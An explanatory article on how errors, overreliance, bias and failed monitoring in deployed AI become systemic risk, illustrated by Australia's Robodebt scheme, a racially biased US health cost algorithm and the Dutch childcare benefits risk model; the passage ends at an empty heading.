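# How errors, overreliance and bias in deployed AI become systemic risk

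## What systemic risk from deployed AI means, and the four pathways

Artificial intelligence (AI) is software that infers from its inputs how to produce predictions, recommendations, text or decisions. Organisations use it to sort job applications, read medical scans, check benefit claims, write computer code and trade shares. All these systems make mistakes, as do the people they assist or replace. A clerk's mistake usually stays in one file, but a fault in software that handles every file can repeat across all of them before anyone notices. Researchers of systemic risk from deployed AI study how single errors grow this way into harm to a whole agency, market or public service.

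A single error can lead to widespread harm through four pathways: errors go undetected, people rely too much on automated outputs, biased decisions repeat at scale, and organisations fail to monitor complex systems. Cecchetti, Lumsdaine and colleagues (2025) name all four in *Artificial intelligence and systemic risk*, which they wrote for the European Systemic Risk Board, the EU body that watches for threats to the financial system as a whole. They rank the difficulty of monitoring as the most important of the AI features that could make financial crises worse.

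Over a billion people use conversational AI every week, according to the United Nations' *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (2026), published in July. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), published in February, gave a figure of at least 700 million weekly users for the leading systems. It also reported that 46% of workers in the United States were using general-purpose AI by the middle of 2025, up from 30% at the end of 2024.

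None of these figures measures how many decisions involve AI. A billion weekly users includes people asking for recipes, while one model inside a benefits agency can decide millions of cases without adding to the user count. Casual and serious use do overlap, though. The United Nations panel reports that about one in four chatbot conversations touches on health or wellness.

### Three meanings of systemic risk

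The term "systemic risk" comes from finance. Jean-Claude Trichet, then president of the European Central Bank, described it in his lecture *Systemic Risk* (2009) as the threat that events inside the financial system make that system seize up and do massive damage to the rest of the economy. The Croatian National Bank's *Systemic risks* (2024) notes that no single definition is generally accepted and quotes the European Central Bank's, in which instability becomes so widespread that it impairs the financial system and endangers growth and welfare.

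The financial concept of systemic risk is based on how losses spread between firms. When a bank with losses sells assets in a hurry, prices fall, and other holders of the same assets lose money even if they never dealt with that bank. The two parties to a contract have no reason to consider its effects on third parties, so, as Trichet argued, the risk to the system may exceed the sum of the individual risks.

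Cecchetti and colleagues identify five sources of systemic risk: short-term funding of assets that are hard to sell, exposure of many institutions to the same shock, chains of mutual obligations, dependence on a supplier that can't be replaced, and heavy borrowing. Shared exposure and irreplaceable suppliers also exist well outside banking. One example the researchers give is a faulty software update from the security firm CrowdStrike that brought down millions of Windows machines, each of which had to be repaired by hand.

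The European Union's AI Act defines "systemic risk" much more narrowly. Under point 65 of the European Commission's *Article 3* page, the risk must be specific to the "high-impact capabilities" of general-purpose AI models, meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. It must have a significant impact on the EU market, either through the model's reach or through actual or foreseeable harm to health, safety, security, fundamental rights or society. It must also be able to spread at scale along the value chain, which runs from the company that builds a model to those that build products on it. A hospital model that only ranks patients falls outside this definition, even if it misranks many patients. Other parts of the Act cover such systems and legally require human oversight for some of them.

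The *International AI Safety Report*, which more than 100 experts prepared under the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, has a broader category and defines it in two ways. In the introduction, Bengio and colleagues define systemic risks as those that result from widespread deployment of highly capable general-purpose AI across society and the economy. In the glossary, they emphasise risks that arise because AI changes human behaviour, organisations or social structures, as distinct from risks that come directly from what the models can do. Lost jobs and weakened judgement both qualify under the glossary definition, even if no model malfunctions.

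This scheme separates the four pathways. Overreliance sits under systemic risks, false outputs under malfunctions, and monitoring under risk management. The 2026 edition omits bias because it narrowed its scope to risks at the frontier of AI capability and left the subject to others, including the United Nations panel. The panel finds growing evidence that poorly designed or poorly tested systems contribute to discriminatory outcomes.

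Here, systemic risk means the risk of harm that spreads beyond one decision through a whole system, such as a benefits agency, a labour market or a financial market. The definition takes the idea of spread from finance but does not require the system to break down, and it covers simple models as well as advanced ones.

Harm from deployed AI can spread by repetition, when one fault affects everyone who depends on the same software, or by propagation, when one error sets off another, as in a bank run. An economist might object, with some reason, to calling repetition systemic. If an agency wrongly refuses a hundred thousand people a payment, the harm is large, but the agency goes on working and no refusal causes the next one. There is less evidence of propagation between AI systems. Bengio and colleagues describe how errors could pass between AI agents (systems that act on their own towards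 a goal) and grow on the way, but they found only limited evidence of this outside the laboratory.

### The four pathways

An undetected error is a wrong output that nobody finds before it does harm. For example, a tenant asks a chatbot to summarise a lease, and the summary gives the notice period as one month when the lease requires three. Nothing in the sentence looks wrong, so the tenant learns of the mistake only from the landlord.

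The United Nations panel explains why. A language model learns from its training text how to turn one sentence into many related ones by changing the subject, the tense or the place. Far more of these changes keep the sentence fluent than keep it true. For example, replacing the name in a correct biographical sentence with another person's leaves it grammatical but makes it false. The result is a hallucination, which is content that a language model invents and presents as fact. Readers tend to take confident prose as a sign of reliability, so the wording doesn't alert them to the error. The same defect is plainer in models that produce scores, because an incorrect score of 7 looks exactly like a correct one.

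Overreliance is relying on an automated output more than its accuracy warrants, as when a driver follows satellite navigation past a "road closed" sign. Some trust in a reliable tool is sensible, because checking everything would use up the time the tool is meant to save. Cecchetti and colleagues describe two ways overreliance can arise in finance. Good results in calm years encourage people to take more risk on a model's advice, even though its training data may include few bad years. Success at one task also leads people to expect success at untested tasks.

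Biased decisions at scale start with a system that errs more often, or more harmfully, for some groups than for others. Suppose a bank's telephone software fails to recognize the speech of callers with a strong regional accent. A clerk with the same problem would affect only the callers who reached that clerk, and they could call again and might get someone else. The software fails the same callers every time, and it also fails them at any other company that uses the same product. Researchers call this shared reliance on one system algorithmic monoculture.

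Average accuracy can hide large differences in error rates between groups. A system that is right 99% of the time for nine-tenths of its users and 89% of the time for the remaining tenth is right 98% of the time overall, even though the smaller group has eleven times the error rate.

Failed monitoring is the hardest pathway to picture because the fault isn't visible from any single position. Suppose an email provider updates its spam filter, and the new version discards messages from a local school. Parents don't get the emails, and the provider's statistics show more spam blocked. Only someone who compared messages sent with messages received, across many families, would find the fault.

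The remedy, in principle, is post-deployment monitoring, which means measuring an AI system's behavior and effects once it is in use. The European Commission's published definitions include a similar practice, "post-market monitoring", in which a system's provider collects and reviews experience from its use in order to correct it. Testing before release cannot replace monitoring, because some faults, such as reliance on outdated information, may appear only in real use.

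Deployed AI systems are hard to assess in practice. Cecchetti and colleagues note that developers may lack an accurate view of their own systems, users may be unable to tell whether an AI agent is doing what they intended, and authorities may be unable to tell whether a system complies with the rules. The United Nations panel adds that evaluators need to examine the whole deployed system, including its tools, surroundings and users, not just the model. It also notes that developers have no common standard for studying patterns of use without invading privacy. Anyone can download an open model and run it where its developer cannot observe how it is used.

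### Two forms of automation bias

Automation bias is a much-studied form of overreliance in which a person accepts a system's wrong output or misses a problem because the system did not flag it. Psychologists call the first an error of commission and the second an error of omission. A nurse who gives a wrong dose because hospital software recommended it makes an error of commission. If the software fails to warn of a dangerous drug combination, and the nurse, who would once have looked it up, assumes the combination is safe, that is an error of omission.

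Both forms predate modern AI. Bengio and colleagues cite studies of aviation and monitoring tasks in which people followed bad advice from conventional automation and overlooked problems it failed to flag. They also report evidence of automation bias in AI-assisted decisions, including medical diagnosis. People may miss signs that something is wrong or believe that the system's judgement is better than their own. A preference for mental shortcuts strongly predicts automation bias.

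In one randomised experiment, 2,784 people worked on a labelling task with suggestions from an AI system, some of them wrong. Participants were less likely to correct a wrong suggestion when doing so took extra effort, or when they viewed AI more favourably. If a review process takes one click to accept a suggestion and ten to correct it, even a sceptical reviewer has a reason to accept. The size of the bias also varies with the task, the interface and how accountable people are for the result, so a percentage from one workplace does not carry over to another.

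Errors of commission and omission need different checks. Reviewers who form an opinion before seeing the system's answer have some protection against accepting a wrong one. But if an agency's staff review only flagged cases, they could still miss every error in the unflagged ones, however good their judgment is. Finding those errors requires someone to examine a random sample of unflagged cases in full.

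### Why rare errors are harder to find

Bengio and colleagues found that hallucinations and many other AI failures had generally become less likely over the year before their report, although systems still commonly made mistakes on more complex tasks. Fewer errors are an improvement, but they also make the checker's job harder.

People miss a larger share of what they are searching for when it is rare, which is called the low-prevalence effect. Psychologists know it best from experiments in which volunteers look for targets in pictures, and the usual practical example is airport baggage screening. Searchers who seldom find anything tend to give up on each item sooner and to need stronger evidence before they say that something is there.

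An example with invented numbers shows why a conscientious reviewer might come to object less often. Suppose she objects to 60% of wrong outputs and, by mistake, to 5% of right ones. In a batch of 1,000 outputs with 200 errors, she raises 120 justified objections and 40 unjustified ones, so three in four of her objections are correct. If a better system makes only 20 errors in 1,000, she raises 12 justified objections and 49 unjustified ones, so about four in five are mistaken. She is as good at spotting errors as before, but a reasonable person who keeps learning that the system was right grows slower to object, and the share of errors she catches then starts to fall below 60%.

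The strength of the effect is less certain when someone is checking a legal brief or a benefits file instead of a picture. Employers might counter it by planting known errors in the work and seeing who finds them. This would make errors less rare for reviewers and let the employer measure how often reviewers catch them. The "reliance drills" that Bengio and colleagues mention, in which organisations test staff for over-reliance on AI, could serve the same purpose.

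### Counting the errors that get through

Human oversight is an arrangement that gives a person the job of reviewing, correcting or stopping an AI system. Its value depends heavily on the catch rate, the share of a system's errors that a reviewer or other check finds before they do harm. A simple formula connects the quantities:

uncaught errors = decisions × error rate × (1 − catch rate)

A hypothetical agency makes 10 million decisions a year with a system that is wrong 2% of the time, which produces 200,000 errors. If reviewers catch 60% of them, 80,000 get through. The agency then buys a better model that is wrong only 1% of the time, which produces 100,000 errors. But the reviewers trust the new model more, check its decisions less carefully, and catch only 20% of the errors, so 80,000 still get through and the public is no better off.

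The formula also shows the limits of this argument. If the reviewers had kept catching 60% of errors, the better model would have cut uncaught errors to 40,000. If they had stopped checking altogether, uncaught errors would have risen to 100,000, more than before the purchase. But a model with an error rate below 0.8% would leave fewer uncaught errors than the old arrangement even with no reviewers, because 0.8% of 10 million is 80,000. Complacency can cancel a modest improvement in accuracy but not a very large one, so anyone who argues that better AI makes the public less safe needs to show which of these situations applies.

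That takes a measured catch rate. But the United Nations panel found that human oversight is not yet a measurable requirement with concrete expectations for when people should intervene and what they should be able to reverse. It also warns that a human reviewer, at the end of a process or at every step, does not automatically improve the outcome. An organisation may know exactly how many decisions it makes and have a fair estimate of its error rate, but only be guessing at its catch rate.

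The formula counts every error equally, though a missed tumour does more harm than a delayed letter. It leaves out correct answers that reviewers wrongly overturn. It also doesn't show whether the 80,000 errors are spread evenly across the population or fall mostly on one group, or whether they are correlated errors, which affect the same cases in several systems at once. Nor does it account for how long a fault lasts. If the errors build up evenly over the year, an agency that finds and fixes the fault after one month has about 6,700 cases to correct instead of 80,000. Monitoring is worthwhile mainly because it limits how many decisions a fault affects.

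### Simple rules and learned models

Some of the best-documented cases of automated harm, including Australia's Robodebt scheme, involved fixed rules written in advance. Whether such software counts as AI depends on the definition. Cecchetti and colleagues use the term broadly enough to include ordinary algorithms. The European Commission's legal text requires that a system "infers" from its input how to generate its output, which a plain formula arguably does not do.

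A fixed rule gives the same answer to the same case every time, and anyone with access can read it. A machine-learning model, by contrast, draws statistical patterns from past data, often in a form that its developers cannot explain. A language model may also answer the same question differently on different days.

Fixed-rule cases are still informative, because much of the danger comes from how institutions use the software. An office will repeat an error, whether it came from a formula or a neural network, if it applies one procedure to millions of people, its staff assume the computer is right, and its complaints process treats each case as a one-off. An institution that can miss a fault in a one-page rule also has less chance of finding one in a model with billions of parameters.

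Rule-based schemes are good evidence of how overreliance and scale work inside an institution, but weaker evidence of how often today's AI systems go wrong. A fixed rule can be much cruder than a learned model, so its error rate is a poor guide to how modern AI would perform on the same task. Some failures of these schemes were failures of law or policy that better software would not have prevented. The schemes also provide no evidence about hallucination, or about models whose behaviour changes after an update.

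## Robodebt: unlawful debts raised automatically in Australia

Robodebt was an Australian government scheme that used software to claim back welfare payments from people who seemed to have earned more than they had reported. It ran from about July 2015 to November 2019. In *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (Robodebt settlement)*, the Federal Court judge Beach (2026) wrote that the government unlawfully asserted debts of at least A$1.763 billion against about 433,000 people. It recovered about A$751 million from about 381,000 of them. The calculation behind the debts was simple enough to do by hand, and officials had documented its flaws before the scheme began.

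### From tax record to debt

Australian law bases income support on what a person actually earns in each fortnight. People on benefits therefore reported their earnings every fortnight to Centrelink, the service through which the Department of Human Services paid them. Employers instead gave the tax office a total for a period, often the whole financial year, even if the person had worked for only part of it.

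The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023), a public inquiry under the former judge Catherine Holmes, described how the department used the two sets of records in an overview that Tasmanian Times' *Report* (2023) reprints. In outline, the process had five steps:

1. The department obtained a person's wage total from the tax office.
2. Its software spread the total evenly over the fortnights in the period, a method called income averaging, and compared the result with what the person had reported.
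3. If the figures suggested an overpayment, the department told the person to explain the difference, usually online.
4. If the person did not reply, could not supply enough detail or simply agreed with the wage total, the averaged figures stood and became the basis of a debt.
5. The department collected the money from later benefits, tax refunds or bank accounts, or sent debt collectors.

The department could also add a 10% penalty, which it called a "recovery fee".

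Robodebt ran on fixed rules, whereas the risk model in the Dutch childcare benefits scandal used machine learning. iTnews' *Robodebt report calls for automated decision-making review body* quotes the Royal Commission's description of the system as "extremely rigid", with business rules that stayed in place until a person changed them.

### How averaging created a debt

Suppose someone earns A$2,000 a fortnight for the first half of the financial year and then loses the job. She spends the remaining 13 fortnights on benefits and correctly reports no earnings. Her employer correctly tells the tax office that she earned A$26,000 that year. Averaging assigns A$1,000 to each of the 26 fortnights, including the 13 in which she earned nothing.

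Assume that the first A$100 of fortnightly income doesn't affect the benefit, and that each further dollar reduces it by 50 cents. The software would then calculate:

overpayment per fortnight = 0.5 × (1,000 − 100) = A$450

total debt = 13 × 450 = A$5,850

She owes nothing. With the 10% penalty, the department would demand A$6,435.

The error lies in assuming that people earn the same amount every fortnight. The arithmetic is correct and every figure that went into the calculation is true, so an auditor who compared the department's data with the tax office's would find a perfect match.

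People who answered honestly could still end up with a debt. Some people logged on and confirmed their employer's name and their earnings, as the letter instructed, because the annual total was right. The Royal Commission found that the department had not warned them it would then average that total over the period the employer had stated and raise a debt based on the result.

Averaging can also err in a person's favour. On the same assumptions, someone who earns A$200 in one fortnight and nothing in the next should lose A$50 in benefits. Averaging gives A$100 in each fortnight, so the person loses nothing. But in late 2014 the department analysed 866,857 cases and found that debts were 13.06% higher with averaging, according to the National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026). This overall figure can hide large errors for particular people, since averaging makes no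 difference to anyone with a steady wage.

Peter Whiteford, a social policy researcher who studied averaging for the Royal Commission, explained in Austaxpolicy that it was unsuitable for many people on benefits because they often don't work standard full-time hours. It was especially unsuitable for students because the academic year and the tax year don't coincide. A student who finishes a course in December and starts full-time work in January spends part of the tax year on benefits and part earning good wages.

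Some people who received a Robodebt did owe money. The 2026 settlement has a separate category for people whose debt, after a proper recalculation, was at least as large as the amount they had paid. The A$1.763 billion is a total of unlawful debts, so it overstates how much the department claimed by mistake.

### Who had to find the errors

Australian agencies had matched welfare and tax records long before Robodebt. They treated a mismatch as a reason to investigate, and each year compliance officers reviewed about 20,000 cases with the strongest signs of overpayment. They read the file, contacted the recipient and, if that didn't settle the matter, required the employer to provide detailed pay information. Officers used averaging in limited circumstances, often after the recipient had agreed that it reflected their real income. The National Anti-Corruption Commission found that this older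 practice had apparently produced few, if any, overestimates or complaints.

According to a November 2014 email, 260,000 people had mismatches in a single financial year, but the department's staff could handle only about 30,000 cases. The email's author proposed calculating debts automatically from tax data without asking employers to verify the data. Information Age's *Crude and cruel shameful Robodebt findings laid bare* describes the aim as making as many interventions in a week as the department usually made in a year.

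The department achieved this by removing the officer's investigation. In the online phase there was "no meaningful human intervention" in calculating debts and notifying people of them, according to the Royal Commission's report, quoted in AIhub's *The flawed algorithm at the heart of Robodebt* (2023). Recipients now had to find the errors themselves, which was difficult. The department asked about earnings from up to five years earlier, but its website had advised people to keep payslips for only six months, and some employers had closed. The debt notices didn't explain the calculation, and staff had left the compliance division's phone number out of the letters so that people would reply online.

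In the 2015 pilots, only about 40% of people sent letters contacted the department, partly because it was writing to former recipients at old addresses. By 27 January 2017 it had used averaging to raise debts against 99,404 people, or 76% of those who had gone through the online process, without evidence of what they had earned in each fortnight. Some of these people may have owed money, so 76% is not the share of debts that were wrong.

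Officials had treated the right to challenge a debt as a safeguard. One employee told the Royal Commission that the consensus in discussions with the department's lawyers in 2014 was that the risk of inaccurate debts already existed and that reviews and appeals dealt with it. That view was more reasonable when an officer had investigated each case first. Under Robodebt, an appeal could be the first time anyone looked at the case. The catch rate in the formula for uncaught errors now depended on whether people received a letter, understood it, had kept their payslips and were confident enough to argue.

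### Five years of warnings

The Department of Social Services, which was responsible for welfare policy, identified the flaw in November 2014. One of its policy officials wrote that averaging did not comply with the legislation, that the resulting debts could be wrong and that he could not see how anyone would defend them in a tribunal or court. In December a departmental lawyer advised that such a debt "may not be derived consistently with the legislative framework". In February 2015 Human Services told ministers that, on Social Services' advice, the plan would need a change in the law. The proposal that went to Cabinet a few weeks later did not mention averaging and stated that no legislation was necessary.

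The online system went live in September 2016 with many faults unresolved. A manager who had helped develop it had resisted the launch, which went ahead while he was on leave. The department moved from a limited release involving about 1,000 people to sending 20,000 notices a week. By October the Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about government agencies, was receiving large numbers of them. In December, complaints about Centrelink debts and data matching almost tripled. News organisations reported on people who had first heard of a debt from a debt collector, and on a young man's suicide.

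The Royal Commission concluded that the government should have abandoned or drastically revised the scheme at the beginning of 2017. A senior manager suggested declaring a major incident so the department could check whether its original assumptions still held, but her superior angrily dismissed the idea. The department paused the online system to make improvements and later resumed it.

The Ombudsman's investigation might have ended the scheme, but it helped the government defend it. Social Services obtained a new opinion from an in-house lawyer, who supported averaging as a last resort without citing any legislation or case law. When the Ombudsman pressed for earlier advice, officials provided the 2014 opinion with a false explanation of why it no longer applied. In April 2017 the Ombudsman reported that the system's debts were accurate based on the available information. Ministers and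 officials then cited his report to critics as proof that the scheme was lawful.

People could also challenge a debt at the Administrative Appeals Tribunal, whose members disagreed about averaging. In June 2016 one member accepted it as reasonable where there was no information about fortnightly earnings. Others set debts aside because an average could not prove what a person had earned. The department did not appeal against these rulings. It followed the tribunal's directions in each case but kept averaging other people's income. The tribunal did not publish decisions at this first level, so others with the same kind of debt could not easily learn of them.

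Settling cases could also keep the averaging method from being examined at a hearing. In November 2016 a departmental lawyer recommended giving up a debt of A$2,495 before a higher-level hearing, even though the first tribunal had upheld it. Defending the claim would have cost more than the debt, and the lawyer also noted that the averaging process might come up in the case. Each settlement could be sensible for both sides, but it left the rule in place for everyone else.

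In 2018 a tribunal member ruled that averaging was unlawful, relying on an article by Terry Carney, a law professor and former member of the tribunal. Social Services then asked an outside law firm for advice. In August the firm sent a draft advising that averaging was not permissible, but the department did not have the draft finalised or act on it.

Two Federal Court cases in 2019 forced a change. A public judgment would have threatened the whole scheme, unlike the earlier unpublished tribunal decisions, which each threatened a single debt. In the first case, the department avoided a ruling by recalculating the debt to zero. It also sought advice from the Solicitor-General, the government's senior legal adviser, who said in September that averaged tax data could not establish a debt without further evidence of steady earnings. The government conceded the second case, and on 19 November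 a minister announced that the government would stop raising debts on averaged income alone.

### Refunds and settlements

In 2020 the government promised to refund what people had paid towards averaged debts and to cancel what they still owed. In 2021 the Federal Court approved a class-action settlement of about A$112 million. The Royal Commission later published thousands of documents, and the claimants used them to argue that officials had known the scheme was unlawful or had been recklessly indifferent to whether it was.

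In June 2026 Beach approved a second settlement, under which the government will pay up to A$548.5 million more. Up to A$475 million of this is for compensation, and the rest covers legal and administrative costs. People who had money taken from them can choose a fixed payment of A$1,750 or ask for an individual assessment. The settlement also covers some people who developed a psychiatric illness after a Robodebt contributed to the death of someone close to them. The government had conceded that it had no proper legal basis for the debts, but the Federal Court of Australia's *Notice of Proposed Settlement* states that the government settled without admitting liability.

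Even compensation depends partly on the people affected taking action. They did not have to register for the first settlement, but they do for the second, and about 116,000 had registered by the time of the judgment.

### Misconduct or automation?

Much of this history supports the view that Robodebt was official misconduct in which the software played only a small part. The National Anti-Corruption Commission investigated six people and found in March 2026 that two had engaged in serious corrupt conduct. One had misled Social Services while officials were preparing the Cabinet proposal, and the other had misled the Ombudsman. The Commission referred neither for prosecution because it lacked enough admissible evidence.

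The inquiries disagreed about how far the blame extended. The Royal Commission found that Scott Morrison, the minister who took the proposal to Cabinet and later became prime minister, failed to ask why the warning about legislation had disappeared. The National Anti-Corruption Commission rejected any finding of dishonesty against him, reasoning that a minister with 51 budget proposals in one submission would naturally rely on his department's assurances. It attributed the misleading of Social Services mainly to the responsible branch's ignorance of social security law, a rushed timetable, pressure from a senior official and the failure to involve lawyers properly. It concluded that competent independent legal advice would very likely have prevented Cabinet from approving the scheme without a change in the law.

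On either account, better software would not have made the debts lawful. Staff could apply the same rule without a computer. In 2015 the department ran a manual version in which staff handled the cases but still relied on tax data to raise a debt if the person did not respond. Data matching had existed for many years without producing a disaster, because an officer investigated before the department demanded money.

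Automation greatly increased the speed and volume of reviews. At the old rate of 20,000 reviews a year, the 866,857 cases in the original plan would have taken about 43 years. At 20,000 notices a week, the department could contact everyone in about 10 months. Automation also extended the reviews to people with weaker signs of overpayment. The Royal Commission pointed out that the earlier manual reviews had probably already recovered most of the money from the years in question.

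The promise of automation also helped win support for the policy. The government expected its package of welfare measures to save A$1.7 billion over five years, mostly through this scheme, and the savings depended on keeping staff out of the process. Without the prospect of those savings, officials would have had much less reason to push an unlawful method through Cabinet. But the online system worked so badly that the department had to bring in many temporary staff to answer enquiries, and the scheme never produced the expected savings.

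The shift in the burden of proof is harder to attribute to the technology. In January 2017 Alan Tudge, the minister for human services, told the prime minister that the main change had been "to put greater onus on the recipient to explain the discrepancy". This was a policy choice, since the department could have sent letters automatically and still refused to raise a debt without evidence of fortnightly earnings. But the plan could not have worked at scale without that choice, because available staff could not have telephoned employers in 20,000 new cases every week. Misconduct and ignorance of the law best explain why an unlawful rule was adopted and lasted so long, while automation explains much of its reach.

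The Royal Commission recommended that Cabinet proposals include any legal advice on whether they need new legislation, and the government had made that change by February 2026. The commission also recommended that agencies publish the rules behind automated decisions, that the tribunal's successor publish important first-level rulings on social security, and that the government consider creating a body to audit automated systems. Services Australia, which succeeded Human Services, says the government accepted 56 recommendations, some only in principle.

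Carney argues in *Access to Welfare Justice after the Robodebt Royal Commission* that the reforms protect individual rights better but do little about the structural sources of harm from automated decisions. With a fault like averaging, a clearer right of review helps someone who already suspects a mistake in her own case, but an auditor with access to the rule could have found the fault in every case at once.

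## Biased risk scores in US health care and Dutch childcare benefits

A risk score is a number that an organisation uses to decide whom to help or investigate first. Robodebt's averaging rule could create a false debt for anyone with uneven earnings, but a risk score can be accurate on average and still treat one group worse than another. This happened in a US health care algorithm because the developers chose a misleading quantity to predict. The Dutch tax authority's model for childcare benefits used nationality as an input.

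### A health score that predicted spending

Many US health systems run care-management programmes, which give patients with complex illnesses extra help, such as dedicated nurses and more appointments. The programmes are expensive, so health systems use algorithms to find the patients who need them most. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examined one of the most widely used of these algorithms. By industry estimates, such algorithms were then scoring about 200 million people in the United States each year.

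Outside researchers can usually see only a commercial algorithm's results. This team also had the algorithm's input data, knew what its developers built it to predict, and could compare its scores with patients' later medical records. The records came from a large academic hospital and covered 6,079 Black and 43,539 white patients, all with health insurance, between 2013 and 2015. The hospital automatically selected patients above the 97th percentile of risk for its programme and asked primary care doctors to consider anyone above the 55th.

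The algorithm used one year's insurance claims, including diagnoses, medicines, age and sex, to predict a patient's total medical costs the following year. Race was not an input. Cost was a proxy target for illness, meaning a measurable quantity that developers train a model to predict in place of the one that matters.

Black patients were considerably sicker than white patients with the same score. At the 97th percentile, they had an average of 4.8 active chronic conditions, compared with 3.8 for white patients. Their laboratory results and vital signs also showed more severe diabetes, high blood pressure, kidney failure and anaemia. Using earlier medical research, Obermeyer and colleagues calculated that the difference in diabetes severity alone implied a 30% difference in the risk of death.

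### Why equal cost did not mean equal sickness

Suppose a health system spends $2,000 a year on each chronic condition of a white patient but only $1,600 on each condition of a Black patient (the numbers are invented). A white patient with four conditions and a Black patient with five would each cost $8,000 a year. An algorithm that predicts costs perfectly would give them the same score, although the Black patient is sicker.

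Among patients with the same number of chronic conditions, care for Black patients cost an average of $1,801 a year less than care for white patients. Black patients had fewer planned operations and specialist visits, and more emergency care and dialysis. Obermeyer and colleagues suggest several reasons. Poorer patients may struggle to get to a clinic or take time off work, even when insured, and Black patients trust the health system less on average. Doctors may also treat them differently. In one trial that randomly assigned Black patients to a Black or a white doctor, those with a Black doctor accepted more of the recommended preventive care.

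The algorithm nevertheless passed the test that its developers would naturally have used. A score is calibrated across two groups if people with the same score have, on average, the same outcome whichever group they belong to:

average outcome (given score, Black patients) = average outcome (given score, white patients)

Black and white patients with the same risk score had nearly equal health care costs. At the median score, Black patients later cost $5,147 and white patients $4,995. In the top 5% of scores, they cost $35,541 and $34,059. But at every score level, Black patients were sicker than white patients. More accurate cost predictions would not have corrected this, because the costs themselves understated how ill Black patients were.

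Comparing averages would not have revealed the bias either. Black patients in the sample had higher average costs than white patients ($8,442 against $7,540) and slightly higher risk scores. But they averaged 1.9 chronic conditions, compared with 1.2 for white patients, so their costs and scores should have been higher still. *Representational Veracity in Data Science Health Research*, published in 2026, argues that the model would have passed a conventional validity check, since cost is a reliable and well-measured indicator of how much care people use.

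There was a reasonable case for predicting cost, since saving money was one aim of the programmes and insurers already had the data. The Society of Actuaries had also judged the ten most widely used algorithms by how well they predicted cost. But the programmes work mainly by preventing medical crises, and they increase some other spending, such as on primary care. So even a hospital concerned only with its budget might have done better to predict avoidable emergencies.

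### Changing the target

To estimate the effect of the bias, Obermeyer and colleagues simulated replacing healthier white patients above the cut-off with sicker Black patients below it, until the Black and white patients near the cut-off were equally ill. The Black share of automatically selected patients rose from 17.7% to 46.5%. The 46.5% figure is closer to an upper bound than a forecast, because the simulation used patients' actual health, which no algorithm can know in advance.

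The researchers then trained three models of their own in the same way, each with a different target. For the 3% of patients each model ranked highest, the table shows their share of the whole sample's costs and chronic conditions, and how many of them were Black.

| Quantity predicted | Share of all costs | Share of all active chronic conditions | Black patients in the group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 16.5% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
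| Avoidable cost (emergencies and hospital stays) | 14.2% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 12.1% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

Predicting illness instead of cost nearly doubled the share of Black patients in the group, without using race. It also made the model somewhat worse at finding expensive patients, so a hospital would have to decide which result mattered more.

The team took its findings to the manufacturer, which repeated the analysis on 3,695,943 insured patients nationwide. At the same scores, Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions in total than white patients. The researchers and the company then tried a target that combined predicted health with predicted cost, which cut the excess by 84%, to 7,758. They planned to include a further improved version in a future release.

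*AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare* (2026) cautions that the original finding came from one algorithm at one medical centre. The manufacturer's replication largely resolves the doubt about relying on a single centre, but other companies' products could behave differently. The underlying problem is still likely to be common, because algorithms across the industry usually predicted cost.

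Later researchers have tried to make such faults easier to find. *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases in Health Care* (2025) tested a method for comparing possible targets before anyone builds a full model. The method identified the problem with using cost as the target with data from only 1,024 patients, 3% of the data available. But according to *Evaluating Algorithmic Bias in 30-Day Hospital Readmission Models* (2024), there was still no agreed quantitative method for checking whether health models already in use were biased.

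Medical societies and regulators have paid much attention to the inputs of clinical tools. *Promoting Equity In Clinical Decision Making* (2023) describes how societies have removed race from clinical formulas, including those for interpreting lung tests. A 2024 civil-rights rule from the US Department of Health and Human Services requires health organisations that receive federal money to make reasonable efforts to identify decision-support tools that use inputs such as race, sex or age, and to reduce the risk that these tools discriminate. Inspecting inputs alone would not have revealed the fault in the care-management algorithm, which did not use race as an input.

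Other data can also reflect race or past discrimination. In *The long road to fairer algorithms* (2020), Matt Kusner and Joshua Loftus give the example of a parole algorithm that ignores ethnicity but counts previous offences, which may depend on how heavily the police watched a neighbourhood.

### The Dutch risk classification model

The Dutch government pays part of the cost of registered childcare, up to 96% for families on low incomes. About 583,000 households received this benefit in 2020. The government pays in advance and reclaims any excess once it knows the family's final entitlement. Paying in advance is vulnerable to fraud, and politicians demanded tougher controls after a criminal group brought people from Bulgaria to the Netherlands, registered them at Dutch addresses and claimed benefits in their names.

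The Dutch tax authority's benefits office began using its risk classification model in 2013. The data protection authority, Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, reconstructed how the model worked in *De verwerking van de nationaliteit van aanvragers van kinderopvangtoeslag* (2020), a report on the use of applicants' nationality. Staff trained the model on examples of correct and incorrect applications. The resulting scorecard gave points for several dozen indicators, such as the distance between a family's home and the childcare centre. The model scored new applications from 0 to 1, giving higher scores to those that more closely resembled the incorrect examples.

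Each month the model scored all applications, and the 100 with the highest scores went to staff for manual review. The benefits office also said that, in principle, staff checked every application scoring above 0.8. A selected family could have its payment delayed and be asked for documents. Reviewers could not see which indicators had produced the score, so although the flag gave them a reason to look for faults, they had no way to judge whether it was justified.

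One indicator was whether the applicant had Dutch nationality. The office's director said not having it raised the risk score, but never enough by itself to make the score high. The model did not distinguish between foreign nationalities, and it treated people with Dutch and another nationality as Dutch. Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens found no sign of dual nationality in the scorecards or training results, although some press accounts, including one in the AI Incident Database, describe it as a major risk indicator. Officials did look up dual nationality in separate investigations of suspected organised fraud.

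Nationality is a legitimate factor in eligibility for the benefit, because foreign citizens must be living in the country lawfully to qualify. But the model had no indicator for lawful residence. Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens concluded that using nationality was unnecessary and discriminatory, and later fined the tax authority €2.75 million for this and other misuse of nationality data, according to Computable.

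Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021) goes further and calls the model racial profiling. The Dutch government replied that the data protection authority had not found that officials ended anyone's benefits because of nationality. Amnesty International answered that selecting people for investigation partly by nationality was itself discriminatory, regardless of what the reviewer did next. Both statements can be true, because a reviewer can treat every file equally even if the selection of files was biased.

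### How past enforcement can shape future scores

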